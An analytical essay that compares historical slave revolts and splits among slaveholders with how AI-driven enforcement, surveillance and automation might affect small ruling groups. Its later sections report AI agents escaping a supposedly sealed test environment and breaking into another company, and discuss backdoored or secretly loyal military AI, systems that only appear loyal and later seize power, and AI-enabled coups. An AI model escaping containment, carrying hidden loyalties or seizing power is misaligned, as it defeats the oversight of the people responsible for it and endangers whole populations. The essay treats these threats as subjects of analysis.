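Genovese counts wars between slaveholding powers as splits in the ruling class. This makes sense from the point of view of slaves looking for an ally, since a Spanish governor might be as useful to them as a rebellious planter. But it hides cases in which unity at home and peace abroad moved in opposite directions. In the BnF's account, the insurgents of Saint-Domingue looked likely to lose only when whites and free people of colour joined forces in 1793. War with Spain and Britain then shifted the balance back in the insurgents' favour, partly because French troops could no longer cross the Atlantic safely. The masters were settling their oldest quarrel as the foreign war began, but a single category of "division" would show only that the rulers were divided throughout.

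War and division among the masters also differ in their timing across colonies. In 1795 French-backed revolts broke out on Grenada and St Vincent in March and on St Lucia in June, and Jamaica's maroons rose in July. The masters of four islands are unlikely to have all turned against one another within five months by coincidence. *Slaves and ‘Free Coloureds’ in the French Islands of the Caribbean* attributes the revolts to the pressures of global war, under which military control of the islands collapsed.

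Grenada had both a foreign war and a bitter internal quarrel, which makes it a good place to compare the two. Britain had taken the island from France in 1763, and its Protestant settlers pushed the French Catholics who stayed, white and coloured, out of public life. A later treaty exempted many of the French from militia service, which deprived the colony of men it needed. Ninian Home, a planter who led the British party, fought every attempt to give the French political rights and became lieutenant governor in 1793. By 1794 the island had about 30,000 enslaved people and 5,500 free people. More than 2,500 of the free people were of mixed descent, and most of these spoke French. The rebel leader Fédon and his officers came from this group. The rebels later killed Home and more than forty other prisoners.

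This quarrel had lasted for thirty years without a revolt on anything like that scale. In the 1780s Britain kept two regiments on the island, about 1,100 men. From 1793 it moved troops away to fight the French elsewhere in the Caribbean, until only 400 to 500 were left, many of them ill. The island had 30,000 enslaved people, so the ratio fell from one soldier for every 27 to one for every 60 to 75. The militia had about 1,000 men on paper, but the planters needed half of them to guard the estates.

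The old quarrel explains who led the revolt and why so many free people joined it, but not why they rose in 1795 rather than 1785. The departure of the troops and the prospect of French help can explain the timing. Barbados went through the same war without a revolt, so war alone was not enough either. Barbados had no resentful French population, but it also had far more whites and little forest for rebels to hide in.

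Grenada's British settlers could have ended the island's internal quarrel, and gained several hundred defenders, by admitting the French to office and the militia, but they could not have ended the war between Britain and France. By grouping the quarrel with the war, Genovese makes the fate of slaveholders seem to depend more on their own good sense than it did.

### Tacky's Revolt in Jamaica, 1760

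The largest slave rebellion in the eighteenth-century British Empire began with no split among the masters. Jamaica's planters and merchants had argued furiously in the 1750s over whether to move the capital to Kingston, but they were not using force against each other. On 7 April 1760, slaves in the parish of St Mary rose under Tacky. *Tacky's Revolt* (Brown, 2020) describes a series of uprisings by more than a thousand people that lasted until October 1761. The rebels killed sixty whites. More than 500 black men and women died in battle, by execution or by suicide, and the authorities transported another 500 from the island for life.

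Foreign war helps to explain when the Jamaican rebels acted. Burnard and Garrigus, in *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica*, agree with Brown that the rebels took advantage of the Seven Years' War, which had begun in 1756. *Slave Rebellion in the Eighteenth Century*, a page from a FutureLearn online course, adds that the rebels planned many attacks for when the navy left to escort sugar convoys to Britain.

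But the war affected every British colony, and only Jamaica had a revolt of this size. Brown attributes the difference to the rebels themselves. Most of the organisers were people from the Gold Coast of West Africa whom the British called Coromantees, and their tactics convinced observers that many had been soldiers. Apongo, whom his owner renamed Wager, had been a military leader on the Gold Coast and a guest of John Cope, who ran the main British fort there. Slavers captured and sold Apongo in the 1740s, and he ended up on a plantation in western Jamaica. Cope, who had retired nearby, entertained him at his table and hinted that someone would buy his freedom and send him home. In the years after Cope's death in 1756, Apongo began organising a war and waiting for the right moment.

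Gold Coast Africans also rose or conspired in Cartagena, Surinam, St John, New York and Antigua. The masters of these places had little in common, so this pattern would be expected if military experience mattered. It is harder to say how much it mattered. People from the Kongo region made up about a quarter of the enslaved in Saint-Domingue, but nobody knows how many of them had fought in the wars there. Even a modest number of veterans might have made a large difference, because most of the European soldiers sent against them had drilled but had never been in battle.

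Terrain also mattered. Genovese points out that maroon leaders could retreat, survive a defeat and learn from it, whereas the leaders of a plantation revolt usually had to risk everything on one attempt. Jamaica's forested mountains let Tacky's followers fight more like maroons. A maroon killed Tacky early in the revolt, but the fighting continued for well over a year after his death.

Good organisation did not bring the rebels victory. The maroons' treaty required them to help the British, and Gott (2020), in *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean*, notes that the authorities mobilised them in 1760 but still needed other troops. The ties that held the rebels together may also have put off people from other parts of Africa. Brown calls the revolt four wars at once: an extension of wars in Africa, a war between black slaves and white masters, part of Britain's war with its European rivals, and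 a struggle among black people over who belonged and who would control the land.

The revolt also changed the masters. According to Burnard and Garrigus, white Jamaicans responded with savage punishments, banned the African religious practice of obeah and made whiteness the main qualification for civil status. White Jamaicans concluded that they would be safe as long as they stayed vigilant and held absolute power over their slaves. The danger they faced in 1760 therefore probably created some of their unity in later decades, which makes it harder to use that unity to explain why later revolts were few.

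### The Carolina and Georgia Low Country

The coast of South Carolina and Georgia poses the opposite problem from Jamaica in 1760. Jordan observed in The New York Review of Books that the region met most of Genovese's conditions for revolt but had only one large revolt, at Stono in 1739, and he left open why. Denmark Vesey's conspiracy of 1822 did not spread beyond Charleston. Many enslaved people in the region spoke Gullah, a language of their own, so they could plan without their masters understanding.

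The American Revolution counts against white unity, the obvious explanation for the survival of minority rule. Patriots and loyalists fought a vicious civil war in South Carolina, and a British army held Charleston for more than two years. Thousands of enslaved people fled to the British or used the confusion to work less, but the enslaved did not revolt.

Regular troops do not explain the calm either, because the region never had a peacetime garrison like Jamaica's. The enslaved were also not too scattered to organise. They lacked mountains but had swamps, and Genovese himself considered the geography favourable.

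The most convincing explanation is that nine slaves to one white is the wrong ratio. Rebels who took a rice district would soon have faced armed white farmers from inland, and after 1789 perhaps the federal army too. Jamaican planters could get outside help only by sea. Stono fits this account, because in 1739 white settlement of the interior had barely begun and the enslaved outnumbered whites by about two to one in South Carolina as a whole. The rebels could also hope to reach Florida, where Spain was offering freedom. In the worked example, *N*, the number of armed rulers, therefore has to include everyone who could arrive in time to help put down a revolt.

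Jordan adds that runaways became active on any significant scale only after federal forces invaded the area during the Civil War. The nearest army was now hostile to their masters, while the runaways' numbers, language and knowledge of the swamps had not changed.

### The enslaved as actors

Some historians object to explaining the end of slavery by divisions among the rulers. C. L. R. James, in *The Black Jacobins* (1938), argued that working in large gangs on the sugar estates had made the slaves of Saint-Domingue something like a modern working class, able to prepare and carry out a mass rising. Carolyn Fick, in *The Making of Haiti* (1990), followed ordinary plantation workers who pursued land and independence, often against the wishes of their own leaders. Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995), argued that whites in the 1790s could not conceive of slaves planning a revolution,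 so they blamed outside agitators or the planters' mistakes, and that later historians have often repeated these explanations. His criticism seems to apply also to a theory in which slavery ends because the masters quarrelled.

An opening for revolt and the people who use it are separate causes. The BnF records that slaves in western Martinique used the whites' civil war to rebel in late 1790, but the revolt was small and slavery there survived. The slaves of northern Saint-Domingue did far more with their masters' divisions. Tacky's followers were well organised but had too small an opening. If a revolt needs both a weak guard and an organised army to succeed, removing either would have prevented success, so crediting one does not make the other less important.

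This answers only part of the objection. The enslaved sometimes caused the divisions among their rulers, as American fugitives did when their escapes set North and South against each other. The evidence is also lopsided, because planters recorded their quarrels in letters, newspapers and assembly minutes, while slaves planning a revolt had good reason to leave no record. A historian who relies on the surviving papers will find more evidence of the masters' divisions than of the slaves' preparations, and will tend to overrate the divisions.

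### How far unity was the binding constraint

The rival explanations and the unity claim can be combined in one inequality. In the worked example, a breakaway camp of *b* men left *N* − 2*b* armed rulers free to guard the enslaved. If a foreign war takes away another *w* men, the rulers keep control only while *N* − *w* − 2*b* is at least *R*, the number of guards they need. Better organisation among the enslaved raises *R*.

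Each armed man in the smaller camp of a split takes two men away from guarding the enslaved, himself and the opponent he ties down, while a posting abroad takes away only the man posted. But wars moved whole regiments. Grenada lost 600 to 700 regulars after 1793, and a split would have needed 300 to 350 armed men in the smaller camp to take as many off guard. The French revolt probably took fewer men from the guard than this two-for-one formula suggests, because many of the French had never served in the militia. In their case, the guard lost only the men who had to fight them.

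By this reckoning, unity was seldom the first condition to fail in colonies where the rulers were outnumbered. In Jamaica in 1760 the planters were united enough, but war had stretched their forces thin. In Berbice the planters were short of soldiers before they disagreed about anything. Grenada's masters had been divided for decades but kept control until the regiments left. Saint-Domingue in 1791 best supports the unity claim, because the colony's factions kept the available forces from working together. Even there, a larger garrison might have made up for the quarrels, and less capable insurgents might not have survived the first winter.

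Unity mattered most when a quarrel among the rulers spread to their soldiers, as at Port-au-Prince, or turned their protector against them, as in the United States after 1860. A ruling group with loyal reinforcements nearby could survive a good deal of discord. One that depended on a few hundred sick men was much more vulnerable to discord, but also to foreign war.

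## What automated enforcement would and would not replace

In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741; available in Econlib's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*), David Hume notes how easily the few govern the many. He argues that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his own guards, the mamluks or the praetorians, "like men, by their opinion".

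Hume divided opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that people benefit from their government and that no other they could easily set up would serve them better. Opinion of right is the belief that rulers are entitled to their power, or owners to their property. He thought a government very secure if opinion of interest prevailed among most people, or just among those "who have the force in their hands". Surinam's rulers fostered opinion of interest among the Rangers by freeing them. Leclerc's black officers stopped holding it in 1802, once they learned that France was restoring slavery.

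If machines carried the weapons, rulers would no longer need their guards' good opinion. But small ruling groups have also depended on things other than guards and their own unity.

| What rulers depended on | Example | What machines would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| People who carry weapons and obey | French soldiers mutinied at Port-au-Prince in 1791 and killed their colonel | Guard, arrest and fight across a whole territory |
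| People who watch and inform | An informer exposed Cinadon's plot at Sparta | Find out who is planning resistance without help from neighbours |
| The labour of the ruled | Half a million enslaved people took their labour from the Confederacy to the Union | Farm, mine, build and carry |
| Technicians and suppliers | Martinique's planters relied on merchants they ended up fighting | Design, make and repair other machines |
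| The tolerance of foreign powers | Thebes invaded Laconia and freed Messenia | Deter or defeat states that have machines of their own |

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of weapon. A person controls a remotely piloted drone throughout. An AI-assisted weapon may track or recommend a target, but a person decides whether to fire. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention, so it alone removes the person who might look at a particular target and decline to shoot.

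Autonomous weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about 2024. These were probably the first such deaths. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew to the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to their operators. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, the operators sent them towards a petrol station. The software in one drone then selected a target, most likely some propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people.

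Last-mile autonomy is much more common in that war. An operator chooses the target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds so that it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decided when to use the guidance. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones that can strike independently have appeared only in select instances. This is probably about right, because the activists want binding rules on these weapons and have little reason to play down their spread.

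Larger autonomous forces are still only planned or forecast. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets by the end of the decade to fly alongside crewed fighters, and it describes the first two it has received as semi-autonomous. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

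Even the drones at Zaporizhzhia needed people to train the software and load the terrain images, and operators to choose the petrol station and launch the aircraft. Any of them could have refused, but none of them had to look at the people who died. With autonomous weapons, people have to decide whether to refuse earlier, before anyone knows exactly whom the weapon will hit, and that probably makes refusal less likely.

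Automated enforcement may also reduce the number of people who could refuse orders. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed what it said was a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified the claim. If each drone could do one guard's work, 30 operators could replace the 6,000 guards in the worked example. A ruler could choose 30 people carefully and pay them very well. But the opinion of those few would matter greatly, because each operator who changed sides would take the equivalent of 200 guards with him.

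The drones in Ukraine cannot do a guard's work. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a weapon is no use to a slaveholder, who wants most people alive and working. Machines that replaced overseers and patrols would have to search houses, distinguish a runaway from someone on an errand, and arrest one person in a crowd without killing the rest. Rulers might manage with less capable machines if the threat of death kept people at work, but those machines would still have to detect who had stopped working.

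### Watching and informing

Human surveillance takes many people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one staff member or informer for every sixty people. Rulers have to pay, frighten or persuade informers, and informers can lie or warn their friends.

Software can already do part of this work. Human Rights Watch described in 2019 how police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for investigation. Officers then visit, question and sometimes detain them, so the system directs a large police force rather than replacing it. The magazine +972 and the Guardian have reported that Israeli software called Lavender generates and ranks targets for humans to approve. The Israeli military denies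 this and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Automated surveillance would have to be extremely accurate to work without human investigators, because very few people are plotting at any one time. Suppose that 400 people in a hypothetical population of 400,000 are planning a revolt, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 396 plotters and 3,996 innocent people, so investigators would still have to find out which of the people flagged, about one in eleven, were plotters.

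Rulers who did not care about innocent people could punish everyone on the list. But if the system ran every week and its errors were independent from week to week, it would flag about two fifths of the innocent population within a year. People who expect punishment whatever they do have less to lose by rebelling. Better software would make fewer errors, and software that could question suspects and check their answers might also do the investigators' work.

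Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Cheap AI labour would let governments watch more people and enforce minor laws selectively against their opponents.

### Suppliers and foreign powers

Rulers who replace soldiers with machines need whoever makes the machines. How much power this gives a supplier depends on how easily its customers can do without it. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers, which sell from $249, inside two of the Zaporizhzhia drones. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia, but buyers can get them on the resale market. When SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised satellite terminals in February 2026, the Russians relied more on drones that relay one another's signals. In both cases the supplier's refusal inconvenienced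 the Russians but did not stop them.

The companies that train the most capable AI models are harder to replace. One of them, Anthropic, an American company, had supplied its model Claude to the US military. In February its chief executive wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

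After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and outside groups were still arguing over that request in November (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

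The appeals court's reasons bear on whether suppliers can restrain a government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. But the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

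A supplier can refuse a government's demands, but the government can penalize it heavily and look for another supplier. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage AI developers from setting safeguards. Still, the company was able to sue the government, and it won one of its two cases. A ruling group that held down most of the population would be unlikely to allow such lawsuits, though it would still need engineers until machines could do their work.

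Of the ways rulers depend on others, machines seem least likely to end their dependence on foreign powers, because rival states can build machines too. Forethought describes one way it could happen, though it hasn't yet. Very rapid AI progress might give one country such dominance that nobody outside it could intervene.

Other governments could also agree not to tolerate automated enforcement, but so far they have agreed on little. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A month later, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva and gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument, but they did not decide whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them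 can block an agreement. The convention applies to armed conflict rather than policing, so even a strict agreement might not cover a government that used such machines on its own people in peacetime.

Export controls leave a similar gap. The two main international arrangements, one for missiles and one for arms and dual-use goods, do not cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

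### The argument that leaders could replace everyone

Forethought argues that AI could remove a leader's dependence on people inside the country all at once. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems could do these jobs better than people and be loyal to a single leader, who would not have to earn and keep their loyalty as he does with human staff. Military competition would push governments to adopt the systems quickly, perhaps without adequate safeguards. A leader could then seize power without human supporters, or seize it with their help and replace them afterwards.

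The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategy, administration, persuasion and cyberattack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that these abilities go far beyond those of 2025. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, but that there is broad disagreement about this. They claim only that such AI is probable enough to be worth studying now. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, but armies still consist mostly of people, and the drones used in Ukraine are far from able to replace soldiers fully.

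They add that a leader would not need to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way. That is a good point about seizing power, but minority rule also means holding a population down for years. A few battalions of machines might take a capital overnight but be far too few to patrol every district. The new ruler would still need the old army and police to work for him, so their opinion of him would matter again until he had enough machines to replace them.

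Automated systems would not necessarily be loyal to one person either. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make government systems follow the law, and their proposals include dividing control of military AI among several officials. They worry that a government in a crisis might buy systems trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. They also describe secret loyalties, in which a developer trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve the state. A ruler who relied on machines would have to trust whoever trained them, much as an emperor had to trust the commander of his guard.

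### Whether machines would obey

In 2026 several AI developers reported that their agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things they were not authorised to do. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment when some of them got out and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) cites both this incident and the spread of armed drones as reasons to adopt rules urgently.

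The incidents show that a capable system may pursue its task by means that nobody approved, and that even professional developers cannot always keep such systems within bounds. They are much weaker evidence about the weapons now in use. The Zaporizhzhia drone simply missed its target, and its software could recognise a few kinds of object but could not make its own plans.

Software simple enough to be predictable cannot do a soldier's job, and systems general enough to do it would be more like the agents that exceeded their instructions. Replacing soldiers would therefore require general systems that are also reliably obedient, which nobody has yet shown they can build. Developers have strong commercial reasons to solve this problem and may do so, and none of these incidents shows that it is insoluble. According to DW (2026), Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly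 weapons without a human in ultimate control.

Disobedient machines would not necessarily help the ruled. Human soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd often do so because they have relatives in it, share its grievances or think the order is wrong. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may harm rulers and ruled alike. Forethought suggests that if a leader stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, they might later seize power from him. That would end his rule without returning power to the population.

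A developer can also train a system to refuse certain orders, and its refusal could work more like a soldier's. But the people who choose the training decide what the system will refuse, so Hume's point would apply to engineers and executives rather than guards. The Anthropic dispute suggests that governments will resist such limits. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

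Even obedient machines could come under the control of someone other than the ruler. Machines that run the same software may share the same flaws, so someone who found a flaw could disable or take over many of them at once. Human armies have rarely changed sides so completely. For this reason, a cautious ruler might keep some human guards even if machines did the work better.

### Rulers who no longer need the labour

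*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without a coup. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped push them towards public education and wider political rights. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would stop going mainly to workers, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content.

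Researchers at Forethought fear that a few people will end up with all the power. Kulveit and colleagues think that even those people might lose it, because they would have to hand more and more decisions to AI systems to keep up with their competitors. If that is right, automation would leave no human ruling group secure.

Both works compare a state funded by AI to one that lives off oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public jobs and subsidies. Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes can still treat them generously, perhaps to keep them quiet. But oil states need human guards and workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine tenths of residents are foreigners,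 who do most of the work. No state has yet been able to do without people, so oil states are only a partial guide to states funded by AI.

Enslaved people had no wages or votes, but they had some leverage because their masters needed their work. In 1792 many slaves in Saint-Domingue returned to the plantations only after negotiating better conditions. This need for labor was a weak protection, since planters there bought new captives to replace those who died, but a master who killed all his slaves would have ruined himself.

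A master profits from holding someone only if the work is worth more than the cost of food, shelter and guarding. Cheap robots would limit what the work is worth, because nobody would pay more for forced labour than for a machine that did the same job. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. Suppose robots could match human workers, which they cannot yet do, and keeping and guarding a slave cost $15 a day (an invented figure). If robots cost $18 an hour, ten hours of forced labour would save a master $180, and he would gain $165. If they cost $1 an hour, it would save him $10, and he would lose $5.

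Cheap automated guards would have the opposite effect. If they cut the cost of keeping and guarding a slave from $15 to $8, forced labour would be profitable again even at the lower robot price. The outcome therefore depends on which technology arrives first. If machines can guard people before they can replace their labour, slavery becomes cheaper to maintain while there is still a reason for it, but there may be nothing to gain from enslaving anyone if the labour is replaced first.

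Rulers who had no use for the majority's work might still want its land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could struggle to meet basic needs even in a rich economy if AI systems outbid them for these resources. The Spartans kept the Messenians on their farms because they wanted the harvest, but in much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted Indigenous people's land more than their labour, and they drove them off it or killed them.

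The majority could then no longer strike, and the rulers would lose nothing if its members died or left. Keeping everyone alive might be very cheap in an economy run by machines, and rulers who felt some sympathy, or some fear of the alternative, might well do it. People who still had land could support themselves and trade with one another outside the rulers' economy. The rulers might need fewer guards to keep these people out than to make them work, since nobody would have to oversee their labour. But these people would also be freer to organise and arm themselves, unless the surveillance reached them there too.

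## Whether unity would be the only constraint left

Machines that could guard, inform and work would free a small ruling group from most of the people it has always needed, but its members could still quarrel. The conclusion that their unity would then be the only limit on their power rests on three premises:

1. The rulers no longer depend on guards, informers, workers or suppliers outside their own group, and no foreign state can interfere.
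2. The people who control the machines can still turn them against each other.
3. A fight between them still gives the ruled an opening.

No ruler today is free of those dependences. If some rulers one day were, they could still fight each other, unless one person controlled everything. It is less clear that the fight would help anyone else. Past splits helped the ruled because the rulers ran short of guards or armed the people beneath them, and machines might prevent both.

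### A civil war fought by machines

In the worked example, 10,000 armed rulers needed 6,000 guards and fell far short when 4,000 of them broke away. Suppose the rulers instead have 10,000 machines, and 1,000 are enough to hold the majority. The owners split into camps with 6,000 and 4,000 machines, and each machine in the smaller camp keeps one in the larger camp occupied. That leaves 2,000 free, twice the number needed, so the majority stays under control throughout the fighting. Too few machines would be left to guard the majority only if the smaller camp had more than 4,500. With human guards, a breakaway group of just over 2,000 was enough to cause a shortage.

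Rival camps also lose most of their reason to bid for recruits by offering freedom. When the fighters were human, 3,000 recruits made the smaller camp the stronger one. If each recruit is only a hundredth as effective as a machine, 3,000 recruits add the equivalent of 30 machines, and the smaller camp still trails by 6,000 to 4,030. It would have to recruit and arm 200,000 people to draw level. With so little to gain, neither camp makes a promise of freedom that it would have to keep after the war.

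Other numbers bring the opening back.

| Situation | Machines free to guard | Machines needed as guards | Recruits the smaller camp needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 against 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 5,200 against 4,800 | 400 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 5,010 against 4,990 | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 6,000 against 4,000, better-organised majority | 2,000 | 2,500 | 200,000 |
| 6,000 against 4,000, each recruit worth a quarter of a machine | 2,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

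The number of machines free to guard the majority, *N* − 2*b* in the earlier formula, equals the difference in size between the two camps. A nearly even split therefore leaves the fewest guards just when a few thousand recruits could decide the war. In a lopsided split, enough machines remain to control the majority, and recruits are of little use.

The table leaves out machines destroyed in the fighting. If the machines destroy each other one for one, the larger camp wins with 2,000 left, still enough. But the camps might attack each other's software instead. If each disabled 95% of the other's machines, only 500 would still work, half the number the guard needs. The ruled would then have an opening until the winner repaired or replaced the rest.

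Some people would also be worth far more in a fight than a hundredth of a machine. Fifty engineers who could each disable forty enemy machines would erase the larger camp's lead. A losing faction would be eager to recruit them, but it could do so by offering money or a place among the rulers. They might then help hold down everyone else, as the freed Rangers did in Surinam.

The ruled also need time to act. Human civil wars have lasted for years, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, subverts the existing political and military authorities. The paper cites this risk as a reason to doubt that a state that won a race to build such a system would remain internally stable. The risk is a good reason to doubt that any particular ruler would be safe, but not to expect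 his subjects to benefit, because the coup could be over before most of them had heard of it.

### Slave soldiers in Egypt

Rulers have tried before to find guards with no ties to the people they control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its security forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers escaped this limit by buying foreign boys and training them as soldiers, known as mamluks. The Turkish guards who killed caliphs at Samarra were an early example.

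In 1250 a group of Egypt's slave soldiers, the mamluks, killed the new sultan, whose father had bought many of them, and mamluks ruled the country until 1517. Lisa Blaydes's *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (2018) describes how separate they stayed from the Egyptians. They came from abroad as children, preferred to speak their own Turkic language and mostly married slave women from their home regions. Ordinary Egyptians had no relatives, patrons or neighbours among them. The Egyptians were not slaves, but taxes on their harvests paid for the army that kept them under control.

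The mamluks were strongly loyal to each other as a group but also fought each other constantly. Rivals deposed or killed all but two of the first thirteen sultans. About 47 sultans reigned in 267 years, an average of less than six years each. Yet no popular revolt ended mamluk rule, though peasants in the countryside sometimes joined bedouin against the regime. Blaydes's account suggests two reasons. Most mamluks lived together in Cairo, where they could combine against a threat, rather than on isolated estates, where they would probably have faced rebellion. They also tied different groups of Egyptians to different patrons, so the Egyptians rarely acted together beyond an occasional riot.

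Mamluk Egypt is therefore good evidence that rulers can fight each other often without losing control of the ruled. But many of these fights were palace coups, and a coup that is over in days ties down few soldiers, so they are weaker evidence of what a long, evenly matched civil war would have done.

According to Blaydes, a conflict between each mamluk's interests and those of the group weakened the sultanate. Mamluks received the revenue from state land in return for their service, but they could not pass on their status or their land grants to their sons. To provide for their families, they turned state land into religious endowments that could pay their descendants. This was not a split, because no mamluk had to use force against another to do it. Blaydes compares land surveys from 1376 and 1480 and finds that the share of farmland supporting soldiers fell while the share in endowments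 rose. She argues that the loss of revenue left the sultanate open to the Ottoman invasion that ended it.

Dependence on slave soldiers may also have made rulers less secure. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how each recruited soldiers. European kings raised their armies through feudal lords, who could demand limits on royal power in return. Sultans with mamluk armies did not need local notables, who therefore had little to bargain with. On this view, kings stayed in power longer because they had to make concessions to their lords.

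The explanation is open to dispute. European crowns increasingly passed to the eldest son, which left rivals with less to fight over and may account for part of the difference. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, an essay on the blog Broadstreet, reports that social scientists have cited the study hundreds of times while historians seem to have ignored it. It suggests that historians would quibble with the study's chronology, since reliance on levies began long before Charlemagne, but that their deeper objection is to the concept of feudalism. The length of a reign also measures the security of the ruler rather than the regime. The sultans' regime lasted more than two and a half centuries, even though individual sultans fell every few years.

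Mamluk sultans lost power to soldiers who had ambitions, comrades and children to provide for. Machines that reliably followed orders would have none of these, so a ruler who owned them would be free of the danger that cut many sultans' reigns short. But he would have to be sure that they obeyed only him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions that insiders slip into the software, and cyberattack as ways to take over an automated army, and concludes that such armies could make coups more likely. A mamluk plotter had to win over other officers, any of whom might betray him, but someone who knew of a backdoor might need no accomplices.

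The human rulers would still grow old and want to provide for their children. Mamluks drained their common property to provide for their sons, and the partners in an automated regime might do the same with shared machines or computing power.

### Whether rulers would fight more without a common danger

Automation would remove much of the fear that gives rulers a reason to settle their quarrels. In the example, guarding the majority used to take six tenths of the rulers' strength and now takes one tenth. They can therefore fight one another over many things that would once have been too dangerous to contest.

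There is some historical support for this. In 1260 the Mongol advance into Syria pushed rival groups of mamluks into an uneasy alliance under Sultan Qutuz. They defeated a Mongol army that September, and before the end of the next month some of his allies had killed him. Relief from the Mongols was not the killers' only motive, because they also had older grievances against him and he had failed to give some of them the posts he had promised. The dictators Svolik studied had no slave revolts to fear, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those who lost power by unconstitutional means. But neither case lets us compare the same rulers under greater and lesser danger from below, which would settle the matter.

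Automation would also give a leader's allies more to lose if he won. If they expected him to replace them with AI after a coup, as Forethought warns he could, they would have good reason to refuse to help him, or to attack him while he still needed them. In the human version of the example, the winner of a civil war still had to share power with the people who had fought for him.

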